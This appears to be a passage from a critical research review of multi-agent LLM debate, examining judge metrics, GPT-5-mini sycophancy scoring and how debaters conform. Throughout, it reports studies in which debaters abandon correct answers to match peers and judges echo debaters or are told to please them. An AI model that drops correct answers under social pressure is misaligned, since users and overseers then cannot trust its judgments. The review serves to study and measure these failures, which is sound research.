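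The judge had much less to do in the three-debater systems. The inferred number of unresolved debates ranges from 11 to 39 per comparison, presumably because two of the three debaters usually agreed and the system could return their answer. The close match with the accuracy gains also suggests that the judge either decided only the debates without a majority or didn't overturn majority answers. If so, these experiments don't show whether it could recognise when the minority was right.

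With only 11 unresolved debates, one more mistake raises the DCR by nine points. With three debaters, choosing at random among three different answers would fail two-thirds of the time, while the judge failed in 80 of the 173 unresolved cases, or 46%. So the higher DCRs probably don't mean that the judge did harm, because the comparison is between its error rate on a few deadlocks and the debaters' failure rate across all their disagreements, including many that they resolved without help.

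### A comparison on the same debates

For two Qwen debaters on MMLU Pro, we can estimate what the formula would have given with a judge. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* reports that, without a judge, about 10% of all these debates, or roughly 100 of 1,000, began in positive disagreement and failed. Since the DCR was 62.67%, about 160 debates must have begun in positive disagreement.

If 83 of the 100 failed debates were still split, the other 17 had lost the correct answer. This assumes that the debaters in the 83 disagreed from the start, which seems likely, since debaters who begin by agreeing have little reason to split later. The judge got 45 of the 83 right and 38 wrong. Adding the 17 that had already lost the correct answer gives 55 failures out of 160, or 34%.

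By this formula, the judge did better than the published DCR of 45.78% suggests, cutting the failure rate from about 63% to 34%. But a coin flip would have cut it to about 37%, so most of the improvement came from requiring the judge to give an answer when the debaters disagreed, and very little came from its skill in choosing between them.

How much this matters depends on how many debates end without agreement. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer medical questions and then debate for one round. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, all three copies gave different answers 0.4% of the time before the debate and 15.2% after it. On another set of 499 medical questions, the figure rose from 5.6% to 14.2%. When three copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 100 questions from that second set, only 2% of the debates ended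 without a majority.

A judge could therefore decide one question in seven in one system and one in fifty in another, so its effect on accuracy would differ even if it was equally good at choosing between answers in both. Leaving out the unresolved debates doesn't solve the problem because, as Wang and Yang note, those debates tend to involve harder questions. In their own results, the debaters' arguments seemed to contradict each other less after debating than when the copies answered independently, but this finding reversed when they included the unresolved cases and gave them the worst possible score.

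Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) use a clearer way of counting in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They ran 6,925 debates on MMLU Pro questions, each between three copies of the same model and without a judge. For each debate, they recorded whether the majority was right at the start and at the end. They broke ties by choosing the answer that came first alphabetically. This rule is arbitrary, but it gives every debate an answer and lets other researchers repeat the count. In the part of the data with published transcripts, they needed the rule for 9.9% of vote counts.

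In one example, a panel of three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions. The majority was right on 152 questions at the start and 151 at the end. The debate turned six correct majorities into wrong ones and five wrong majorities into correct ones, so the total barely changed.

Li and colleagues calculated that keeping the opening majority's answer would have prevented 251 such losses across all the models, but also 804 corrections. Counting only the losses would have made the debates seem to do more harm than good. The DCR reflects some corrections, because it falls when a debate begins split and ends in correct agreement. But with three debaters, it falls by the same amount whether they keep a correct two-to-one majority or overturn a wrong one, although overturning a majority is a better test of the debate.

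The same method would work for a judge. Researchers could record the answer a fixed voting rule would have produced from the debaters' answers, then record the judge's verdict on the same transcript, and count how many answers the judge corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong. Giving no credit for ties hides this difference, because even a random choice then looks like an improvement.

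### The judge on its own

Comparing these systems with the judge model answering alone also shows what the debate adds. Without a debate, Qwen3-32B answered 66.46% of the MMLU Pro questions and 85.50% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly. The table shows how many percentage points above or below those scores the systems with a Qwen judge were.

| Debaters | MMLU Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
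| 2 Llama | −0.86 | −0.25 |
| 3 Llama | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| 2 Qwen | +4.64 | +1.15 |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | +5.84 | +0.99 |
| 3 Qwen | +6.34 | +0.58 |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | +7.74 | +1.15 |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | +5.84 | +0.90 |

When only Llamas debated, the system scored slightly below Qwen alone in all four comparisons, but the differences are too small to mean much. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb that when two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. That is about 1.5 points on MMLU Pro and 1.0 on CommonsenseQA. A difference needs to be roughly twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

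These four results therefore don't show that the Llama debates made Qwen's answers better or worse. Someone who could use Qwen as the judge would have done about as well by asking it the question once, whereas a system with two debaters and five rounds needs at least ten debater replies and a verdict.

This result makes sense because the judge had to pass on the two Llamas' answer whenever they agreed, even if it would have answered correctly itself. Its own ability could matter only where they still disagreed, which was in about 57 of the 1,000 MMLU Pro debates, based on the inferred counts. The judge did help in those debates. The two-Llama system with a judge scored 2.70 points higher on MMLU Pro than a single Llama, and the three-Llama system scored 3.40 points higher. By Wang's rule of thumb, these gains are on the edge of what chance could explain.

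When Qwen was also a debater, every system beat Qwen alone. The gains on CommonsenseQA are about the size of the standard error or smaller, so they could easily be chance. The gains on MMLU Pro are much larger, but the baseline is somewhat uncertain. Qwen's score of 66.46% can't come from a single run on 1,000 questions, because each question is worth 0.1 points. The researchers may have averaged several runs or used a different number of questions for Qwen alone. If they used an entirely separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would rise to about 2.1 points, but the smallest gain, 4.64 points, would still be more than twice that.

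The judge accounts for little of these gains. Three Qwen debaters scored 72.10% on MMLU Pro without a judge, 5.64 points above Qwen alone, and the judge added 0.70 points. Two Qwens and a Llama were 6.54 points ahead without a judge, and the judge added 1.20. Adding a judge to two Qwen debaters raised accuracy more, from 66.60% to 71.10%, but the inferred counts suggest that flipping a coin instead of using the judge would have raised it to about 70.75%.

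The overall scores don't show how often Qwen alone would have been right on the questions the debaters still disagreed on, so we can't tell how much the arguments helped beyond what Qwen already knew.

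## Whether the link between sycophancy and failure shows copying

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* attributes judges' failures partly to sycophancy, based on a correlation. On CommonsenseQA, line-ups whose judge had a higher sycophancy score tended to have a higher DCR, the rate of failed disagreements. The correlation was 0.639, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. The researchers took this as a sign that the failures were "partly driven by copying debaters' answers without sufficient independent evaluation". A similar score for debaters had a correlation of 0.902 with how often they abandoned correct answers.

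The link between sycophancy and failure shows that judges fail by copying only if the sycophancy score measures copying, the correlation is not due to chance, and copying caused the failures. There are reasons to doubt all three. The researchers also told the judge to be more or less agreeable and found that its accuracy hardly changed. This seems to contradict their explanation, but the experiment may just have been unable to detect an effect.

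### How GPT-5-mini scores a judge

GPT-5-mini reads the record of the judge's decision and replies with only a number from 0 to 100. A score of up to 20 means independent reasoning, 41 to 60 means "moderate copying", and above 80 means "pure echo of others".

The scoring prompt defines a sycophantic judge as one that picks an agent's answer without proper independent evaluation, puts agreement with the agents above correct judgment, or fails to reason independently when the agents disagree. GPT-5-mini must also consider whether the judge based its decision on the question and on correct reasoning, whether it chose an agent's answer without proper justification, whether the agents' reasoning influenced it, and whether its decision process shows independent thinking. GPT-5-mini returns only a number, so a reader can't tell which of these factors raised a particular score.

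To rate debaters, GPT-5-mini compares each reply with what the other debaters wrote in the previous round and checks whether the debater changed its reply to match theirs without reasoning of its own. The researchers average these ratings over rounds and over the other debaters.

### What the score picks up besides copying

GPT-5-mini can rate a judge as sycophantic even when the judge follows its own prompt exactly. The judge has to choose one agent's answer, consider the logic, evidence and reasoning in the debate, and explain its choice briefly. The scoring prompt penalizes the judge for giving little justification for its choice and for being influenced by the agents' reasoning.

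GPT-5-mini has to rely on the judge's explanation, which the judge writes after its verdict and which may not show how it reached that verdict. In the cube problem, a judge could add 7, 11 and 13, find that Debater 1 is right, and write only that Debater 1's factorisation is complete. This would read like an endorsement even though the judge had checked the answer. Another judge could pick Debater 1 for its confident tone and then write out the sum in its own words, which would look independent. *The Silent Judge* (2025), which studies models that grade other models' work, cites research showing that a model's written reasoning can hide the shortcut it used.

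Wrong verdicts may also raise the sycophancy scores that GPT-5-mini gives. The scoring prompt has no answer key, but it includes the phrases "correct reasoning" and "correct judgment", and GPT-5-mini can probably answer many CommonsenseQA questions itself. If it identifies a verdict as wrong, it may well rate the judge as less independent. The sycophancy score would then rise with the failure rate whether or not the judge had copied anything.

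As an extreme case, suppose GPT-5-mini gave every right verdict a 30 and every wrong one a 60, regardless of how the judge reached it. The average score would be about 41 in the line-up with the lowest DCR on CommonsenseQA (35.51%) and about 48 in the one with the highest (59.09%). The correlation between score and DCR would be exactly 1, even though the score contained no information about copying. Real scores also vary for other reasons, which could easily lower the correlation to 0.639.

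Researchers who study human graders call this kind of spillover a halo. A grader's general impression of an essay affects the marks for its grammar, its structure and everything else. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested for a halo in 12 language models, including Qwen3-32B, that together graded 2,377 student essays. When a model gave all its marks for an essay in one reply, the marks reflected a common impression, and asking for each mark separately halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models showed a stronger halo than trained people. Averaging repeated ratings made them more stable but not more accurate, so running GPT-5-mini several times on each verdict wouldn't remove a halo.

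Comparing the scores with human ratings would help, but *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* reports no such comparison. Results in other studies vary widely. *FIGS* (2026) had two models rate sycophancy towards users on a four-point scale. Their agreement with human labels was 0.75 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human raters' agreement with one another was lower, at about 0.60. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 300 texts and found a correlation of only 0.14 for deference, the lowest of the five traits tested. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model.

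In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), GPT-5-mini's ratings of sycophancy in relationship advice were closer to human ratings when it graded its own answers than when it graded those of Gemini 3 Flash. None of these studies had a model rate a debate judge, so they don't show how accurate the scores in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* are. But they show that a model's sycophancy ratings can be good or nearly useless depending on the trait and the text, so the missing comparison matters.

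### A correlation between seven averages

The researchers calculated the correlation "across all CommonsenseQA settings", and elsewhere they refer to seven settings. These are presumably the seven line-ups, each of which gives one average score and one DCR for its Qwen judge. With seven points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.639 runs from about −0.22 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with a very strong positive link, no link, or a weak negative one. If there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in eight. The interval uses Fisher's transformation, the standard method, which assumes that the points are independent. These line-ups answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty may differ.

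A correlation of this size would need at least ten data points to pass the usual 5% threshold. Even if the true correlation is 0.639, a linear relation with the sycophancy score would account for less than half of the variation in the DCR (0.639² ≈ 0.41, or about 41%).

The DCRs are also uncertain, because the judge decided few debates in some line-ups. Using counts inferred from the published percentages, the table compares the judge's wrong verdicts with the number we would expect if its error rate were 42% in every line-up.

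| Debaters on CommonsenseQA | Judge's DCR | Split debates | Wrong verdicts | Expected at 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 41.27% | 63 | 26 | 26.3 |
| 2 Llama | 41.18% | 34 | 14 | 14.2 |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 35.51% | 107 | 38 | 44.7 |
| 3 Qwen | 50.00% | 12 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 3 Llama | 38.89% | 18 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 59.09% | 22 | 13 | 9.2 |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 50.00% | 36 | 18 | 15.0 |

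The highest DCR, 59.09%, comes from only 22 debates, and four fewer mistakes would have lowered it to 41%. The seven rates differ about as much as they would by chance. A chi-square test, which adds up the gaps between actual and expected counts, gives 5.8, and chance alone would give 6 on average.

The judge's reliability may still have differed between the seven line-ups, since the test would miss moderate differences in so few debates. But if most of the variation in the DCR is chance, differences in the judge's sycophancy can explain little of it. A correlation could still appear by coincidence, or because the sycophancy score depends on individual verdicts. Wrong verdicts could get worse scores because they involved more copying, or simply because GPT-5-mini marked them down for being wrong.

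Average rates also don't show whether the judge copied a debater in the debates it got wrong, which we would need to know before blaming the errors on copying. Suppose the judge echoes a debater in 40% of its verdicts in one line-up and 60% in another, and its error rates are 35% and 45%. The line-up with more echoing also has more errors, but within each line-up, the echoed verdicts might be wrong no more often than the rest.

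### Why the debaters' correlation is higher

The correlation for debaters, 0.902, is much harder to explain by chance. Even with only seven data points, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.99. The researchers concluded that debaters who gave up correct answers tended to do so "through superficial agreement rather than independent reasoning".

Part of this correlation follows from how the two measures work. When two debaters disagree and the correct one changes its answer, it usually adopts the other's answer. That change counts as abandoning a correct answer, and GPT-5-mini also uses agreement with the other debater to score sycophancy. A debater that changed its answer after carefully weighing a misleading argument should get a lower sycophancy score than one that simply gave in, but only if GPT-5-mini can distinguish the two cases.

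The number of debaters probably also affects both the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score. The researchers describe the negative agreement rate as how often an agent abandons a correct position, but their formula counts disagreements in which at least one debater had the correct answer and, a round later, none does. One change of mind can remove the correct answer from a two-debater debate, while in a three-debater debate someone else may still hold it. Two-debater line-ups will therefore tend to have higher rates even if each debater is just as firm. The researchers also found higher sycophancy scores with two debaters than with three, so mixing the two sizes would strengthen the correlation.

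Some debaters would also have changed their answers without any influence from the others. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer MMLU-Pro questions and then reconsider the ones on which they disagreed. In one condition, the copies couldn't see one another's answers, but they still changed 37% of their own. They changed 452 of about 1,918 correct answers (24%) to wrong ones. A debater that abandons a correct answer after reading a wrong one may therefore be copying it, or may have been going to change its answer anyway.

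### Other reasons for high scores and failures

Hard questions could raise both the judge's sycophancy score and its failure rate. When the judge can't work out the answer, it is more likely to be wrong, and its explanation will rely more on what a debater wrote because it has less reasoning of its own. If this explains the link, making the judge less sycophantic would change its explanations more than its accuracy.

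A persuasive debater with a wrong answer could have the same effect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that, when judges assessed answers to questions about images, ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate attempts to persuade them. This happened without the user pressure that studies of sycophancy usually involve. A debate judge may likewise test a bad argument, miss the flaw and accept it, which is a failure of checking rather than copying. If the judge then repeats the argument in its explanation, GPT-5-mini could reasonably give the judge a high score.

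The number of debaters could affect both sycophancy and failure in judges too. On CommonsenseQA, the judge's DCR averaged 39% in the line-ups with two debaters and 49% in those with three, possibly because a guess is less likely to be right with three answers to choose from. A judge that has to cover three debaters in one brief explanation may also seem to justify its choice less fully, which could raise its sycophancy score. Three line-ups of one size and four of the other are too few to separate the effect of size from that of sycophancy.

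### Telling the judge to flatter

A more direct way to test whether sycophancy causes failures is to vary how sycophantic the judge is. The researchers adapted eight system prompts for the judge from a set that Chen and colleagues had made to study models' personalities. At level 1, the judge is told to insist on correct answers even if that means disagreeing with the agents. The middle levels combine respect for the agents' views with accuracy. The level 8 prompt describes a sycophantic judge whose "primary goal is to please the other agents", even if that means sacrificing factual accuracy. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B served as judges, and the debaters kept their ordinary prompts.

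Accuracy barely changed across the levels of sycophancy. On CommonsenseQA, it stayed at around 86% to 87%, both with one Qwen and one Llama debating and with two Qwens and one Llama. It was similarly steady on MMLU Pro. The researchers see this as evidence that centralised debate is resilient, and recommend giving the judge a moderate or fixed level of sycophancy without worrying much about which.

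This is hard to reconcile with the claim that copying causes judges to fail, because a judge that tries to please the debaters should then fail more often. One explanation is that judges compare the answers on their merits even when their instructions favour flattery. Kim and Khashabi (2025) provide some support for this in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They tested eight models, including Llama 3.3-70B, on five sets of multiple-choice questions, including CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro. Each model saw its own answer and a conflicting one from another model. The models accepted the conflicting answer more often when a user gave it in reply to their own than when they saw both side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. A debate judge also sees the answers side by side, and neither is its own, so it may be under even less pressure to give way.

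Another possible explanation for the same result is that the prompts gave the judge almost no opportunity to be sycophantic. When the debaters disagree, the judge can't agree with one without rejecting the other, so an instruction to please both doesn't favour either answer. When they agree, even the strictest judge has to return their answer.

Overall accuracy also can't change much if the judge can affect only a few questions. Suppose that on 5% of questions, the debaters still disagree when the judge decides, and at least one debater has the correct answer. If the judge's error rate on those questions rises from 40% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point. That drop would barely show in a chart, even though the judge would have gone from slightly better than a coin toss to slightly worse.

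For the line-up of two Qwens and one Llama, the judge could change accuracy even less. By the inferred counts, it decided about 22 of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, or 1.8%. The system would have scored 85.9% if the judge had got all 22 wrong and 87.7% if it had got them all right. Provided the debates went much as they did in the main experiment, accuracy had to stay close to 86% or 87% whatever the judge did, so that result is not evidence of resilience.

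The line-up of one Qwen and one Llama is a better test, because the judge decided about 107 questions. An overall accuracy of 86% to 87% would mean that the judge got between about 59% and 70% of them right, while tossing a coin would have given 85.2% overall. The instruction to flatter therefore probably didn't make the judge do much worse than chance, though it might have reduced the judge's small advantage over chance.

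The researchers don't report the judge's sycophancy scores at the eight levels, so it isn't clear whether the prompts changed how it decided or only how it wrote. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that instructions about tone can greatly affect what debaters say without changing their answers much. Recent models, including GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, debated 50 opinion questions. The debaters reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies when given friendly instructions, depending on the line-up, and in 10% to 19% when given hostile ones. Yet a debater's final choice matched its first in at least 92% of cases. The study tested debaters rather than judges, and the questions had no correct answers, but a judge told to flatter might similarly write a kinder explanation and choose the same answer.

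Similar prompts seemed to matter more for the debaters in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. When a Qwen and a Llama debated CommonsenseQA questions without a judge, accuracy ranged from 78.95% to 82.06% across 81 combinations of levels, and was highest when prompts told both debaters to be independent. Some of this range must be luck, since it is the gap between the best and worst of 81 results. Still, a debater can please its opponent by changing its answer, while a judge can't please both debaters when they disagree.

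Even a stronger test with these prompts would show only whether sycophancy affects the judge's verdicts. A judge can also copy an answer because it is listed first, sounds confident or comes from a more capable model. An instruction to be honest or flattering might not change these tendencies. So neither the steady accuracy nor the correlation shows whether judges check the arguments or copy the answers.

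### Measuring copying debate by debate

At most, the correlation is a reason to look for copying in individual debates. The researchers could do a better analysis with the data they already had by comparing the scores of right and wrong verdicts across the roughly 292 split debates on CommonsenseQA, instead of comparing seven averages. If those debates were independent, the 95% margin around a correlation near zero would be about ±0.12. The actual margin would be somewhat wider because many of the questions recur in several line-ups.

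A larger sample wouldn't stop GPT-5-mini from marking down wrong verdicts. To reduce that problem, the researchers could average the score over only the right verdicts in each line-up and check whether that average still predicted the failure rate. They could also borrow two safeguards from Qian, who scored debaters' replies with a grader that didn't know the debater's model or assigned tone, and compared the grader's ratings with those of people.

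Changing what the judge sees would be more informative than having another model rate its explanation. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which discusses sycophancy towards users, points out that a single score can show how much a model agrees but not why. Changing the input can narrow down the reason. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge had to assess whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave the work a score of 0.99. When it saw the same evidence with a false warning from a supposed expert, it again confirmed the 200 rows but gave a score of 0.70 and failed the agent. Only the warning had changed, so it probably caused the difference, if the judge's verdicts are stable when nothing changes.

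That last condition needs checking because models can change their answers on reconsideration without any information from other debaters. In the experiments by Hao and colleagues, the share of MMLU-Pro answers that changed this way ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. To account for this, they had each model answer again under three matched conditions: with nothing from the other debaters, with only their answers, and with their full reasoning.

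The same design would work for a judge. Researchers could first find questions that the judge answers correctly on its own, much as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a model as sycophantic only if it gives the right answer under a neutral prompt. They could then use debates in which the debaters disagree and at least one gives the correct answer. Suppose the judge abandons its correct answer in 10% of cases when asked again, in 25% when shown the debaters' answers, and in 35% when also shown their reasons. The answers alone would account for about 15 percentage points, which would be good evidence of copying because an answer without reasons gives the judge nothing to check. The reasons would account for another 10 points. Replacing them with equally fluent but empty reasons would show whether the judge had been responding to the arguments or to their tone.

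## How far debaters conform before the judge reads

When debaters converge on a wrong answer, a judge that must choose among their answers will also be wrong. A judge that can give its own answer could still correct the mistake, but it has less reason to look for one without a disagreement to show that at least one debater is wrong. How much a judge can add therefore depends on how much the debaters still disagree, and how many of them are still correct, when it reads the transcript.

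### Near-unanimity in one round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how quickly disagreement disappears. Seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, decided whether short computer programs were correct. Shu calls them judges because they evaluate code, but they debate one another, and a majority vote, rather than a separate judge, decides the outcome.

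The 600 programs were other models' attempts at tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of programming problems. Running each problem's full set of tests showed which attempts were correct. Each debater first gave a verdict alone. In each of three later rounds, it saw the other six debaters' verdicts, each with up to 400 characters of reasoning, and then decided again. The verdicts were shown without names and in random order.

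The table covers the 291 programs that were usable in every round. Shu dropped a program as soon as any debater's reply contained no readable verdict.

| Round | All seven agree | Programs split 4–3 | Verdicts changed | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

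The first round produced 93% of the total rise in unanimity. The majority was wrong on 24 programs before the debate and 22 by the third round, an improvement that could easily be chance. Of the 24 wrong votes before the debate, 16 were split, but all 22 in the third round were unanimous.

Shu concludes that debate erased a useful warning sign, because two-thirds of the errors had started with a split vote. But for these 291 programs a split vote was a weak warning, since most of the correct verdicts had started with one too. Calculated from the percentages, about 176 of the opening votes were split and 9% of those were wrong, compared with 7% of the 115 unanimous votes. A narrow margin was a better warning. Across all 600 programs, the opening majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs with a 4–3 vote and on 85.5% of the rest.

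Many of those close cases dropped out of the experiment. Of the 277 programs lost in the first round, 31.1% had begun with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of the programs that remained. The opening majority had been right on 70.8% of the lost programs and 92.0% of the others. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without its votes, unanimity among the other six debaters still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so a single erratic model didn't cause the result. But that check covers only 298 programs and still leaves out the contested ones. We don't know whether debaters converge as completely on the cases where a judge would be most useful.

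The pattern appears in mathematics as well as code. On 141 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition questions, one round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

### Agreement without anyone to agree with

In the first round of the code experiment, 96.3% of the changed verdicts (260 of 270, excluding six cases where the other debaters were tied) moved towards the majority verdict the debater was shown. Conformity could explain this, but so could debaters correcting their own mistakes, because the majority was right on about 92% of these programs.

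To separate these explanations, Shu repeated the first round from the same opening verdicts under three other conditions. In one, debaters took a second careful look without seeing anything from the other debaters. In another, they saw the others' real verdicts but no reasons. In the last, they saw random verdicts with stock justifications unrelated to the program. The table covers the 280 programs usable in every condition.

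| What the debaters saw | All seven agree | Share of full debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Opening verdicts, before a second look | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts and stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Nothing from the others | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasons (full debate) | 93.9% | 100% |

Having debaters take a second look without seeing their peers produced about four-fifths of the rise in unanimity, so most of that rise can be explained without social pressure. Many of the opening disagreements may have been careless verdicts that the models corrected on a second reading. Asking for another look may also have pushed them all towards the same default verdict.

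Full debate added 4.3 percentage points over verdicts alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Even this small gain may not reflect persuasion, since adding the reasons also made the prompt longer. On the other hand, 400-character excerpts may have been too short for some good arguments.

A debater that would have changed its verdict on a second look alone may still have changed it in the debate because of the majority. The unanimity figures also don't show which answer the debaters agreed on. In one case, a debater that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

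The results with random verdicts are harder to interpret. Of the changes debaters made, 89.5% went towards the displayed majority, which Shu takes as a sign that they followed it. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so six of them would produce a "correct" majority about 92% of the time. A debater inclined to withdraw objections on a second look would usually have matched that majority without following it. Panels reached unanimity less often with random verdicts than with none, which is better evidence that the verdicts influenced debaters.

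Other experiments suggest more social influence. Hao and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-4o kept its answer to an MMLU-Pro question when it reconsidered alone. When it saw only the other debaters' answers, it switched to one of them in 29.3% of those cases. This is fairly direct evidence of copying, at least on questions where the debaters disagreed.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a larger role for reasons than Shu did. They showed each debater another's answer, reasoning or both, and measured how much this changed the probability the debater gave to the other's answer. Across Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, reasoning generally had more influence than the answer alone, though the balance varied by model. This needn't contradict Shu's result, because a reason can shift a debater's preference without changing its verdict, and Shu counted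 only whether seven verdicts matched.

Debaters can be influenced by a reply without checking its reasoning. Batra and colleagues also made debaters answer immediately after reading the others' replies, before writing any reasoning of their own. Among Qwen3.5-9B debaters that went on to change their answers, this forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when they reconsidered alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. The debaters may have tested the arguments while reading, but many had settled on an answer before they wrote any reasoning. A judge that later reads this reasoning may be weighing a justification that played no part in the decision.

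### When an outside check arrives too late

Shu also tested whether outside evidence could correct the panel. Shu ran each program on a fixed fifth of its tests and used the result, pass or fail, as a vote. This vote replaced each debater's vote in turn, giving 291 × 7 = 2,037 cases in every round.

With an odd number of voters, replacing one vote can change the result only if the margin is a single vote. With seven voters, for example, a 5–2 majority becomes 4–3 at worst and still wins. A 4–3 majority loses only if the replaced vote came from the winning side and the new one goes to the other side.

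Before the debate, the new vote changed the result in 8 of the 2,037 cases, each time for the better. It changed no results after any round of debate. Two programs still had a 4–3 split after the first round, but none did from the second round on, so from then on even an infallible check couldn't have changed a result with one vote.

The eight corrections came from two programs, each with four majority votes that the check could replace, so they are little evidence of how useful the check was before the debate. The average gain was 0.39 percentage points, with a confidence interval that reached zero. The evidence that the debate reduced the check's opportunities to make corrections is much stronger, because it follows from the vote counts. A judge that can overrule a majority doesn't have this limit, but after the debate it needs some sign other than a close vote to find the doubtful cases.

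### Correct answers that disappear

Shu's panels became more unanimous without becoming less accurate, but in other debates, models have abandoned correct answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate in ten groups of three, each a different combination of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each group on samples of 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and averaged the results over five runs.

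On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points. The largest fall overall was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistrals dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. More debaters switched from a correct answer to a wrong one than the reverse, and a debater was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other debater shared it. Promising the models a reward for correct answers didn't significantly reduce these losses. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar weakness in small models that evaluate answers. When three Qwen3-4B debaters disagreed at the start, a debater with the correct answer gave in to faulty reasoning in 35–40% of cases.

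Wynn and colleagues didn't have the debaters reconsider alone, so some of the losses might have happened without a debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included that comparison. Ten copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice, either after reading the other nine copies' answers or after seeing only their own previous answer. A majority or plurality vote decided the result.

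The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B on two question sets. GSM-Hard contains math word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. Isolated self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

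The largest gap was for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where self-correction scored 48.3% and debate 20.7%. In the last round, debaters that held a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time. Conformity doesn't explain this well, because fewer copies gave the most common answer after debate (42.3% on average) than after self-correction (55.2%). Reading nine other replies seems to have disrupted Ministral's reasoning without making the copies agree more.

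Bertalanič and Fortuna also recorded how often at least one copy ended with the correct answer. That share is the highest score a judge could reach if it had to choose among the final answers. The table gives the results for MMLU-Hard.

| Model | Vote after debate | Best possible judge after debate | Vote after self-correction | Best possible judge after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 87.7% |
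| Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 81.0% | 65.3% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 69.3% | 47.7% | 89.3% |

A judge that had to pick one of the Llama debaters' answers would be wrong on at least 30.7% of questions, compared with 10.7% if the copies had worked alone. Some of that difference arises because copies working alone give more varied answers. Ten copies guessing at random among four options would include the correct one 94% of the time, but this helps a judge only if it can tell which answer is correct.

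The researchers blame much of the loss on sycophancy, which they report at rates of up to 85.5% in their main experiments. Their further results for a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B give reason to treat that rate with caution. In those results, the rate counts every debater whose answer matched the others' most common answer, including those that had held it all along. It therefore measures how much the debaters agreed, which may have little to do with copying. In the final round on MMLU-Hard, for example, the rate was 97.4%, although only 2.2% of answers changed.

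### When debate corrects errors

Results from the same reasoning model provide some evidence for debate. On 100 MMLU-Hard questions, its ten copies scored 86% by voting before the debate and 90% afterwards, compared with 87% after self-correction. On GSM-Hard, debate lowered the score by one point. Both changes are too small to show much about whether debate helps.

Debate also raised accuracy in 9 of the 30 comparisons by Wynn and colleagues. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas improved from 88.4% to 92.8% on GSM8K, and a group with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. In the larger experiment by Li and colleagues, far more majorities changed from wrong to right during debate than from right to wrong, though the models might have made some of those changes without reading one another's responses.

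Debaters who copy can copy a correct answer. Of the GPT-4o answer changes that Hao and colleagues attribute to seeing the other debaters' choices, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. On questions where the debaters had disagreed, individual accuracy was higher after full debate (45.87%) than after self-reflection (42.17%). But debate did not improve the majority vote. Compared with self-reflection, it corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong, so both methods scored 77.35% across all 4,900 questions.

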